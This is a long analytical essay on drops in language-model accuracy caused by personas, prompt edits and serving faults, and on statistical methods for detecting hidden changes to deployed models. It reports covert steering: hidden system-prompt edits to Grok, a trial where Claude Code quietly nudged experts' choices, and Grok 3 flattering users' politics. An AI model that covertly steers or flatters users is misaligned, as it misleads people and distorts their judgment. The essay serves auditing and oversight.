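Hu and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of personas without losing accuracy. They trained a small add-on to reproduce answers that a persona had improved, and a switch that turned it on only for suitable questions. With the add-on, Qwen's MMLU score stayed at 71.7%, while its average refusal rate on three safety tests rose from 60.3% to 63.7%. A persona prompt raised refusals more, to 67.3%, but lowered the MMLU score by 2.7 points. For Llama, the add-on preserved accuracy but didn't increase refusals.

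### Competing instructions, shorter reasoning and answer format

Competing instructions may explain some losses of accuracy, such as when a prompt demands doubt during a proof that the model could complete confidently, but they don't explain the general pattern. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode, which interferes with recalling facts. Longer personas lowered accuracy more, which fits this idea. But "banana" also lowered accuracy, though it is not an instruction, and accuracy rose with the calibrated-confidence prompt, which contained several instructions.

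Shorter reasoning is a better explanation where the model normally writes out its working. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of the data-extraction exercises in Tülu 3's training data, which usually call for a one-word answer. Although the rewritten questions didn't ask for short answers, Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, changed little in length or accuracy. This suggests that the style triggered a habit in Tülu 3 rather than making the questions harder. An explicit length limit in a product could have a similar effect more directly.

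Shorter reasoning can't explain the MMLU results, because Hu and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer letters immediately after the question, before the models could write any reasoning. It also fits the doubt prompt poorly, since adding caveats at every step would probably make reasoning longer. A length limit may have cut off some of these longer responses, which might explain part of the loss in accuracy. GPT-4o, used to check the reasoning, flagged logical errors in 46.2% of MMLU-Pro Math responses without the doubt prompt and 50.6% with it, an increase much smaller than the 12.1-point fall in accuracy. On MATH500, logical errors became slightly less common while accuracy fell.

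A change in answer format explains much of the most dramatic persona result. *LLMs on Drugs* (Doudkin, 2025) asked GPT-5-mini to act as if it were on various drugs while answering multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge, with 100 questions per condition. The drug persona came before the question in the user's message, and a system prompt told the model to end with the letter of its answer.

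| Persona | Correct answers | No readable answer | Correct among readable answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 45 | 21 | 57 |
| Cannabis | 30 | 38 | 48 |
| Cocaine | 21 | 55 | 47 |
| LSD | 19 | 53 | 40 |
| Alcohol | 10 | 60 | 25 |

The scoring program marked answers without a letter as wrong. If the readable answers had stayed 57% correct under every persona, the increase in missing letters alone would have caused 63% to 81% of each loss in accuracy. Doudkin notes that the model often began reasoning correctly but never gave a letter.

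The remaining loss is also uncertain. The program accepted the first option letter it found in a response, so it might have read the "A" in an ordinary sentence as an answer. This mistake would affect chatty responses most. With the alcohol persona, the readable answers were right 25% of the time, the rate expected from picking letters at random. A 300-token limit also probably cut off some responses, which may explain why even the sober model scored only 45%.

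Answer format also partly explains the random-word results. A model that must answer in one token gets no credit if it begins with "The", even if the right answer would have followed. Letting the models answer freely removed most of the loss for Gemini and GPT-5-nano, but not for Qwen2.5-7B, which still lost 3.9 points.

A persona could lower MMLU scores by making a model favor one letter regardless of the question, even though Hu and colleagues' scoring method always produces a letter. Llama's 21.8% in social science is about what a model would score if it nearly always chose the same letter. The conversation scores also suggest that Llama kept its knowledge. With matching expert personas, its accuracy on MMLU's science questions fell from 58.9% to 45.1%, while its rating for science conversations rose from 8.28 to 8.75 out of 10. Ten conversations are too few to prove that the answers were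 as accurate as before. Counting how often Llama chose each letter, with and without the persona, would test more directly whether the persona made it favor one.

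## The length limit in Claude Code, April 2026

Most of the evidence on personas and instructions to express doubt comes from prompts that researchers wrote for experiments. In April 2026, one line in the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used programming agent, seems to have lowered performance in a similar way. In Claude Code, a Claude model uses tool calls to read files, edit them and run tests, and it can write text to the user between calls. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, reports that the line, which limited the length of that text, made the model's programming worse.

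### One line in the prompt

Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote much more than Opus 4.6. To shorten the output, the company used further training, changes to the product and new instructions. One instruction was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail.

Several weeks of internal tests showed no fall in scores, and Anthropic released the line with Opus 4.7 on April 16. The company was already investigating complaints about Claude Code. As part of that work, its engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each one, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

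The worse programming counts as an alignment tax, but the shorter text does not. The instruction did not apply to customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API.

Anthropic doesn't explain why the limit made the models perform worse. The model may use the text between tool calls to plan or to identify results that look wrong, and the company says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it "smarter on hard problems". But the less wordy Opus 4.6 showed the same 3% drop.

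Anthropic also says that the line hurt quality "in combination with other prompt changes", which makes the ablation harder to interpret. Suppose a model scores 80% with neither of two instructions to be brief, 80% with either one alone, and 77% with both. Removing either line restores all 3 points, so ablating either one would make it look responsible for the whole loss. A test of one line before the other was added would show no loss. This could be one reason the early tests missed the problem, although Anthropic mentions only the broader set of evaluations.

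### Three changes, one stream of complaints

The complaints had started in early March, about six weeks before the length limit existed. Anthropic traced them to two earlier changes as well.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had made the model slightly less intelligent but waits much shorter. A message in the product explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7.

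The other change, on March 26, was meant to save money and time when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again at every later turn and kept only the most recent block. The model gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

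| Dates in 2026 | Lower default effort | Earlier reasoning discarded | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Yes | No | No |
| March 26–April 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| April 7–9 | No | Yes | No |
| April 10–15 | No | No | No |
| April 16–19 | No | No | Yes |
| Models affected | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Two people using Claude Code in the same week could therefore have had different experiences. Someone who set the effort back to high and always started new sessions would have avoided both March changes. Anthropic calls the idle sessions a "corner case", but in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 open at once and estimated spending more time in them than in recently started sessions.

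Many Anthropic employees used a different build of Claude Code from the public one, so they were less likely to notice the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the reasoning bug hard to reproduce, and it had also passed human and automated code reviews. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Outside researchers face the same confound. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, in which Claude's reasoning became shallower and it increasingly edited code without researching it first. Either lower effort or discarded reasoning could produce that pattern. Such logs can show that Claude's behavior changed, but they can't separate the two causes unless they also record each session's effort setting and idle time.

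The length limit arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so for anyone who switched models that day, a before-and-after comparison mixes the effects of the two. Comparing April 10–15 with April 16–19 is cleaner for users who stayed with Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists more than 30 other changes to the software on April 16.

The changelog entries for that day don't mention the length limit. One commenter quoted by InfoQ found it deceptive to publish benchmark scores obtained with one system prompt and then change the prompt without notice.

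### What the 3% figure leaves open

Anthropic doesn't say whether the 3% fall is in percentage points or relative to the starting score. If the starting score was 80%, a fall of 3 points gives 77%, and a relative fall of 3% gives 77.6%. If it was 40%, the relative fall would be only 1.2 points.

The company also doesn't give an error margin or the number of tasks. By the standard error formula for two separate scores, a drop from 80% to 77% is statistically significant at the usual threshold only if the model attempts about 1,400 tasks with each prompt. A drop to 77.6% needs about 2,200. A paired comparison would probably need fewer. The same arithmetic applies to the weeks of clean results before release, because a test too small to detect a 3-point loss will usually show no regression even if there is one.

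Multiple comparisons may be a problem too, because Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how many lines it removed. If it removed 20 lines and ran 10 evaluations, about five of the 200 comparisons per model would show a significant loss by chance.

The agreement between the two models makes chance a less likely explanation. If their errors were independent, a given combination of line and evaluation would show a significant loss in both models by chance only once in 1,600 tries. Across 200 combinations, the chance of at least one such result is roughly one in eight. But this calculation assumes that both drops were significant, and Anthropic doesn't report whether they were.

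The machines that run a test can also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the same Claude model scored 6 points higher on the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 with unlimited computing resources than with strict limits. It recommends skepticism about differences below 3 points on public leaderboards until the test set-ups are documented and matched. An ablation avoids most of this problem if both prompts are tested on identical machines at about the same time. That would be normal practice, but the April account doesn't describe the set-up.

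Removing the line was still sensible without strong evidence, because the main downside was longer output. A general claim that length limits make models 3% worse at programming would need much stronger evidence. InfoQ calls the result a "3% quality drop", although it came from a single evaluation.

InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after April 20. The user wrote a script that intervenes before each edit to counter them, and InfoQ treats the resulting improvement as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. This support is weak because InfoQ gives no measurements, and the script's extra checks might improve the code whatever the system prompt contains. The user's claim is compatible with Anthropic's account, since the company could have removed the length limit and left other requests for brevity in place.

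### New controls and a much shorter prompt

After the incident, Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and continue the line-by-line ablations. It built tools that make prompt changes easier to review, and told its developers to apply instructions written for one model only to that model. It also committed to a trial period and gradual release for any change that might reduce intelligence, and to having more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code.

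These measures address the main weaknesses in the original testing, but they don't include a promise to tell users when the prompt changes. Anthropic did open an account on X to explain its product decisions.

Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that each model had its own system prompt by July. A designated engineer has to approve every edit. Wu said the team could not be completely confident that an edit improved the output. The team had first tested whether Claude completes programming tasks, and was adding tests for habits that annoy users, such as stopping partway to ask whether to continue.

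Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the team had also removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Older models kept the full version. One deleted passage told Claude to write no comments in its code by default. The replacement tells it to match the style of the surrounding code, which also works in a project that needs long comments. Anthropic had found that rules in the system prompt often contradicted the user's request or a project's own instructions, and that the model had to think about how to resolve the conflict.

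This suggests that newer models don't need most of the old prompt, but it doesn't show that the old prompt made them worse, since Anthropic reports no gain in scores. Some of the removed text, such as instructions for reviewing and verifying code, moved to separate files that the model can open when needed. Anthropic also gives no scores or error margins for its claim of "no measurable loss", so the claim is open to the same doubt as the clean results before April 16.

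OpenAI does report a gain from shorter prompts. In advice for GPT-5.6 that Willison quotes, the company says leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal programming tests and used 41–66% fewer tokens. As with Anthropic's 3%, it is unclear whether the score gain is in percentage points or relative to the original score.

### ChatGPT in 2023: changed behavior or lost ability

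An earlier dispute over whether a model had gotten worse also involved shorter answers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI offered through its API at the same time. The scores are percentages.

| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| Counting the "happy numbers" in a range | 83.6 | 35.2 |
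| Programs that pass their tests exactly as written | 52 | 10 |
| The same programs with non-code text removed | 52 | 70 |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6 | 82.4 |
| Questions that require searching several Wikipedia passages | 1.2 | 37.8 |

The programming score alone is misleading. In June, GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which made the file invalid, so only 5 of 50 programs ran as written. With the marks removed, 35 passed, compared with 26 in March. The improvement is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The rise on the Wikipedia questions is also partly due to formatting, because the search software couldn't read some of the March version's correct answers.

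Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) summarized their response to the study as "no evidence of capability degradation". They had argued this at length in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, where they distinguish what a model can do from what it does in response to a particular prompt. They expect ability to stay fairly constant after pretraining, while further training can change behavior a great deal.

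Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in the prime-number test. In the study's first version, all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. When they tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of the model labeled almost all of them prime, and the June version labeled almost all of them composite. In their view, both versions were guessing, and only the usual guess had changed.

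Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, which produced the scores in the table. The March version could have scored 84% on this balanced test by looking only at the last digit. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with any factor below 30, but Chen and colleagues included them, and about 67% of the composite numbers in the study's range end in 5 or an even digit. A model that called those composite and everything else prime would get 100% of the primes and 67% of the composites right, for a total of about 84%. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 relied on the last digit, though in one published response it did wrongly state that 4,323 is not divisible by 3. The scores are therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 could test for primes in March or that it had lost the ability by June.

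The happy-number test is harder to dismiss. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4 gave answers averaging 2,164 characters in March and 10 in June. Without the request for reasoning, the March version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%. The June version was therefore no worse at answering directly, but it had stopped writing out its working when asked, and its accuracy fell to about the level of a direct answer.

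This looks like unused ability, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. But Chen and colleagues didn't try other ways to get the June version to write out its steps, so the scores don't prove that the ability was still there. Further training is the most likely cause, but the study can't confirm it because OpenAI hadn't disclosed what it changed between the two versions.

The distinction may matter little to a user. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a business whose software stops working gains little from knowing that a new prompt might fix it. Zou, who co-wrote the study, says in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is "very difficult to say, in general" whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse.

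### Faults in the servers, August and September 2025

Answers can also get worse when neither the weights nor the prompt has changed. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributed several weeks of complaints about Claude to three faults in the systems that run it.

The first fault, on August 5, sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, but a routine change to how requests were distributed raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of August 31. From August 25, a second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third was in a shortcut for finding the most likely next words, which sometimes dropped the best one. This depended on unrelated details of how the system was running, so the same prompt could work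 once and fail the next time.

An average score can easily miss a fault of this kind, because

average loss = share of requests affected × loss on those requests.

If misrouted answers were 10 points less accurate, the first fault would have lowered Sonnet 4's average accuracy by 0.08 points at the start and by 1.6 points in the worst hour. Some users would have seen accuracy drop by nearly the full 10 points, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

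Anthropic concluded that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations" and promised more sensitive tests, run continuously on the systems that serve customers. Seven months later, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems Claude Code users were reporting. Two of the three causes, the effort setting and the length limit, were part of Claude Code itself, so a test that sent questions straight to the model through the API would have missed both.

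## Undisclosed edits to Grok's prompt, and how outsiders detect hidden changes

Anthropic published an account of what had gone wrong with Claude Code. When a company publishes nothing, or only a partial account, outsiders have to work out from the model's answers whether something changed. The best-documented example is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on its own website and on the social network X. Edits to Grok's system prompt clearly changed what it wrote in 2025, but it is much less clear whether they also made it less accurate, because the people who studied Grok mostly measured the political leaning of its answers.

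### The edits of February, May and July 2025

In February, users discovered that an update to Grok's system prompt had stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee and reversed the change. That month, Grok 3 also listed Trump first when asked who deserved the death penalty in the United States. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that xAI added an instruction not to comment on such questions while it looked for the cause.

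At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt of the bot that replies to users on X. For several hours, the edit led Grok to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) gives a picture of a dog as another example.

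xAI explained that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that the edit had bypassed the company's review process. It did not name the person responsible. It never released the wording either, as Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, point out. Grok itself produced a supposed copy for the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci, but Platformer warns that chatbots make things up, so the copy is poor evidence.

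On July 8, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported new instructions telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Grok also posted antisemitic replies that month, and xAI blamed a prompt describing it as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (The Decoder, 2025) describes how Grok 4 had been searching X for Musk's position when users asked what it thought about a controversial subject. xAI had changed the prompt again by July 15 and announced that change, so not every edit was covert.

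### Whether xAI kept its promise

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It also promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI has partly kept the first promise. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reported that xAI regularly released the full text of its prompts, including those for Grok 4 and the bot on X. It found no such openness at Google DeepMind or Meta. xAI's prompt collection was still public in 2026.

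But the collection has had at least one gap. In July 2025, Willison noticed that the line xAI blamed for the antisemitic replies was missing from the history of its published prompts. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically. Without that, readers can't be sure that Grok is using the published prompt.

### Off-topic replies and lost ability

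A benchmark would mark Grok wrong for answering a question about a baseball salary with a paragraph about South Africa, but the model almost certainly still had the ability to answer correctly. A *Wired* report quoted by Platformer describes replies that started on topic and then veered away. The behavior also stopped within hours, and The Decoder reports that xAI fixed it by restoring the earlier prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights.

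The following day, May 15, Grok wrongly cast doubt on the well-documented figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that the edit may have included a general instruction to distrust mainstream narratives, which Grok then applied to a subject it was not meant to cover. If so, the edit made Grok less accurate on an unrelated question. But when the article appeared, xAI had not said whether the edit and the reply were connected, and nobody outside the company can test this without the edit's wording.

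None of these accounts includes benchmark scores from before and after an edit. The closest is a political test by the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters put 41 questions from an opinion survey to Grok through its API, which lets software query the model directly. They repeated the questions under the system prompts xAI had used over time. This design is appropriate because it changes the prompt and can keep the model the same.

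By July 11, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy, and about a third had moved to the left, mainly on social issues, according to the newspaper, as quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). The net shift to the right could be due to chance. Suppose 22 answers moved right and 14 moved left. If each of those 36 had been equally likely to move either way, the standard error of the difference would be √36 = 6 answers, so a surplus of eight is only 1.3 standard errors. The split by subject is more suggestive than the total. A business version without xAI's usual prompt gave more neutral answers, according to The Decoder. Neither result measures accuracy, because questions of political opinion have no correct answers.

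Removing a prompt does not always bring back the old answers. After xAI withdrew the February instruction, Grok's replies about Musk, Trump and misinformation stayed milder than before. The Decoder takes this as a sign that xAI was also using other controls, such as further training. That is plausible, but an ordinary model update could have had the same effect.

### A false claim rated 70 out of 100

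Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, came closer to measuring accuracy. They asked more than 25 versions of Grok, Claude, GPT and Gemini to rate a statement's scientific reliability from 0 to 100. The statement begins with accepted ideas about evolution and kinship, then draws the unsupported conclusion that migration and mixing erode an evolutionary benefit of keeping populations distinct.

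In November 2025, Grok 4 Fast rated the statement 70 on average through the API, and Grok 4.1 Fast rated it 74.8. Most users of X get the Fast versions by default. The researchers write that every other model scored between 15 and 35, but their results include 40 and 45 for two Gemini models, and 50 and 54 for the Fast versions of Grok with reasoning on. Grok 3 and the ordinary Grok 4 scored 30 and 24. All the models agreed on simpler material, rating a textbook statement about natural selection at 95 or more and a refuted theory of inheritance at 5 or less.

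The audit relies on one false statement. The researchers asked Grok 4 Fast to rate it 20 times with randomness set to zero, and the model answered 70 every time. Those 20 answers are close to a single measurement, and nobody knows how much rewording the statement would have changed the rating. A passage that mixes accepted science with a false conclusion also has no exact correct rating, although 70 is clearly too high.

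More unusually, the score depended a lot on the date and on where the researchers asked. The table gives average ratings of the false statement, with the range in parentheses where it matters.

| Grok version | Date | API | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | October 27 – November 3, 2025 | 24.8 | 33.2 (10–92) |
| Grok 4 | November 8–11, 2025 | 24.8 | 71.0 (70–75) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 23–24, 2025 | 74.8 | 71.7 |
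| Grok 4.1 Fast | February 14–15, 2026 | 75.0 | 5.5 (0–42) |

Scarso and colleagues attribute the jump in early November to a "silent patch". On November 7, Musk had reposted a message about an update to Grok's system prompts, but xAI released no documentation. The API score did not change, so new weights for Grok 4 probably did not cause the jump. A new prompt is one remaining explanation. Another is that the website started sending its free users to Grok 4 Fast, which scored exactly 70 through the API two weeks later. That switch could have produced the new score without any change to the prompt.

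The researchers interpret the near-zero scores of February 2026 as a breakdown rather than a judgment, partly because 13 of the 15 answers were just "0" with no reasoning. This is weak evidence, because their prompt told the models to output only a number, and zero is a defensible rating for a false claim. However, the other two answers, 40 and 42, do show that the model was unstable.

Other models besides Grok also answered differently through the API and on the website. Gemini 3 Pro rated the statement at 15 through the API and about 36 on its website. Claude Opus 4.1 rated it at 25 every time through the API but refused to rate it in all 15 attempts on the website. A website can differ from an API in its system prompt, filters, randomness and model version. The researchers couldn't set any of these on the websites, so they can't attribute any of the gaps to a prompt, and they acknowledge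 that they don't know the cause.

### Two releases of Grok compared

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) compared Grok 3, tested in February 2026, with Grok 4.3, tested in July. Scripted users revealed their politics over several messages, asked whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

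Grok 3 usually refused to answer until users pressed it a second time. It then told them roughly what they wanted to hear, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 stopped doing this for liberal users, with whom it averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, but it still averaged 0.83 with strongly conservative users. If refusals count as 5, the overall average was 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3, so an audit that reported only that average would have nearly missed the change.

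A new release can change the weights, safety training and instructions at once. Timoneda states that the comparison shows a change in behavior but not its cause. The comparison also used the API, so it may not reflect the prompt that X users get. Because xAI no longer offers Grok 3, nobody can now test it with a different prompt.

The main part of the study also asked about climate change, where answers can be more or less accurate, unlike opinions on abortion. On a scale where 10 matches the scientific consensus, Grok 4.3 scored 9.64 when a user just asked the question and 6.78 when the user had first expressed strong doubts. Timoneda assigned the users' views at random, so those views caused the difference between doubters and others. Grok scored only 8.35 even with users who strongly accepted the evidence, which suggests that some of the drop came simply from having a conversation first.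 This loss of accuracy came from text written by the user, not by xAI.

### Experts who followed a hidden lean

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomized trial suggesting that careful users may not notice when someone has slanted a model's instructions. Fifty specialists in causal analysis spent about an hour with Claude Code, estimating whether an advice program had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative. The analysis involved four choices, each between two defensible methods. For each choice, the agent had instructions in a hidden system prompt to make an honest case for one option, which was picked by coin flip.

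The participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, since a coin flip had picked that option. Even if each person's four choices count as a single observation, the standard error is about 5 points, so chance can't explain the gap. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) also reports that 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

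The effect on the final decision is less certain. The agent was also randomly assigned to lean toward expanding or ending the program, and this shifted participants' recommendations by 17 points, which was not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, the four earlier leans together predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* ("Experts follow the agent without noticing"), adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, cautions that the task was fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects that people resist more when a question matters to them.

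The trial shows that a slanted prompt can change what experts conclude without any sign of it in their own accounts. Users' impressions are therefore an unreliable way to detect such a prompt, and detection requires measurement. The trial doesn't show a loss of accuracy, because both options were reasonable in every case.

### Comparing answers over time

Kröger and Barkett monitor a model by asking it the same questions before and after a possible change. They adapted a test called Prompt Detective, which Levin and colleagues published in 2025. The test needs only the text of the answers, so it works on a closed product.

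1. The auditor writes a few open-ended questions on a sensitive topic and collects several answers to each. Kröger and Barkett had GPT-4o write five questions per topic.
2. Later, the auditor collects the same number of answers again.
3. A separate program turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The auditor averages the vectors in each batch and measures how closely the two averages, μ₁ and μ₂, point in the same direction: s = μ₁·μ₂ / (‖μ₁‖ ‖μ₂‖).
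4. For each question, the auditor shuffles the old and new answers together, deals them into two random piles and recalculates s. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share that gave a similarity as low as the real one or lower.
5. A p-value below 0.05 raises an alarm.

If nothing has changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, so randomly shuffled batches should differ about as much as the real ones.

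To test the method, the researchers added religious or conspiracy-minded instructions to short system prompts for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and left some prompts unchanged as a control. They also tried one edit to the long prompt that xAI had published for Grok 4. Across all the experiments, the test missed 10 of 454 changes (2.2%) and raised 5 false alarms in 196 unchanged cases (2.6%). The 37 changed cases for Grok all used the same edit, so they show that the test can detect that edit in a long prompt but provide little evidence about other edits.

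An auditor who runs the test daily at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year. The Bonferroni correction for 365 tests lowers the threshold to 0.00014, and the auditor then needs at least 7,300 shuffles per test to get a p-value that small. The extra shuffling adds little work because it requires no new answers, but the test will miss more small changes at the stricter threshold.

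The test is also too sensitive to small changes. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt can trigger it. A prompt that includes today's date might trigger it every day, and a bot that searches X will write different answers as the news changes. Yet because the test compares averages, it could miss an edit that pushed half the answers in one direction and half in the opposite one. It will also miss an edit that affects only topics the auditor didn't ask about, as with the triggers reported in DeepSeek-R1. Auditors can't apply it retrospectively unless someone saved answers from before the change.

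### Testing whether a published prompt is in use

Levin and colleagues designed Prompt Detective for a different purpose, to let a company check whether another service had copied its system prompt. The steps are the same, except that the first batch comes from a reference model running the known prompt and the second from the suspected service.

Outsiders could use this version to check xAI's promise by running Grok through the API with the prompt from GitHub, putting the same questions to Grok on X, and comparing the answers. The shuffling again limits false alarms to about 5%, provided that the prompt is the only thing that could differ. That condition is hard to meet here because the bot on X may use a different version of Grok or different search tools, and xAI's published collection includes text that it inserts before prompts sent through the API. An alarm would show only that the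 two set-ups differ somewhere, which doesn't prove that xAI published the wrong prompt.

A result that shows no difference is also ambiguous. The test's output in that case is "insufficient evidence", because two different prompts can produce answers too similar to tell apart with the sample collected. More questions and more answers make a missed difference less likely.

### Testing which model is answering

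Auditors can also check whether an API still serves the model its provider claims, since the provider might substitute a smaller model or a compressed copy to save money. The auditor needs a trusted set of reference answers, either generated by running the model's open weights or saved from the provider's own API. The auditor then uses a two-sample test to check whether the reference answers and the API's current answers could have come from the same distribution.

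One simple statistic compares how alike the answers are within each set and between the two:

D = similarity within the reference set + similarity within the new set − 2 × similarity between the sets.

Suppose a model must pick one of two words, and similarity is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The reference model picks the first word 60% of the time, and the interface picks it 40% of the time. Two answers from the same set match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and two answers from different sets match with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so D = 0.52 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.08. Identical distributions would give 0. The auditor can use the same shuffling method to judge whether 0.08 is larger than chance would produce.

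The number of answers this takes depends heavily on the size of the change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from p₁ to p₂ at the usual threshold, the auditor needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers from each source. For a shift from 60% to 40%, that is about 94. For a shift from 60% to 55%, it is about 1,530. At these sizes the test still misses one real change in five and raises a false alarm in one unchanged case in 20. Spreading the answers over many different questions helps, because a substituted model will probably differ more on some than on others.

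This kind of test could help explain the jump on Grok's website in November 2025. If the website had switched to Grok 4 Fast, its answers to a wide range of questions should have matched that model's API answers rather than Grok 4's. A mismatch with both would have suggested a new prompt or some other setting. But a hidden system prompt also changes the answers, so the test can't separate a new model from new instructions without further comparisons. Testing through an intermediary adds another difficulty. Scarso and colleagues stopped using OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many models, after scores obtained through it differed by up to 10 points from those obtained directly from the providers.

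### Tracking token probabilities

Some APIs return the probability the model gave each possible next token along with the text, which makes small changes much easier to detect. If the probability of "Yes" falls from 60% today to 59% tomorrow, an auditor who sees only the text needs about 38,000 answers from each day to have an 80% chance of noticing. With the probabilities, the auditor needs only enough readings to average out the small variations that occur when servers process requests in different combinations.

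The auditor sends a short fixed prompt, asks for a single token and records the logarithm of its probability. If the probability changes from 0.60 to 0.59, the logarithm changes from −0.511 to −0.528, a difference of 0.017. If readings from an unchanged model vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, about six readings from each day, or six tokens a day, would be enough for the same 80% chance of detection. As with the other methods, the auditor sets the rate of false alarms by choosing the threshold, and frequent checks require a stricter one.

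The method is hard to apply mainly because the bot on X shows only text, and an API that returns probabilities may not use the consumer product's system prompt. In November 2025, Grok 4's rating of the false statement stayed at 24.8 through the API while its rating on the website more than doubled, so an auditor tracking the API would probably have missed the change. The method can also pick up harmless changes, such as a move to different hardware, that shift the probabilities slightly.

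This test is so sensitive that it can detect changes that don't affect accuracy. If the probability of "Yes" falls from 60% to 59%, a model that picks the likeliest word will still answer "Yes", so its accuracy on that question stays the same. The other tests have this problem to a lesser degree, since they can flag a friendlier tone or a corrected typo as readily as a false claim about history. Auditors can use an alarm as a cue to save the model's answers and run a benchmark to measure accuracy.

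## Designing an audit that isolates the effect

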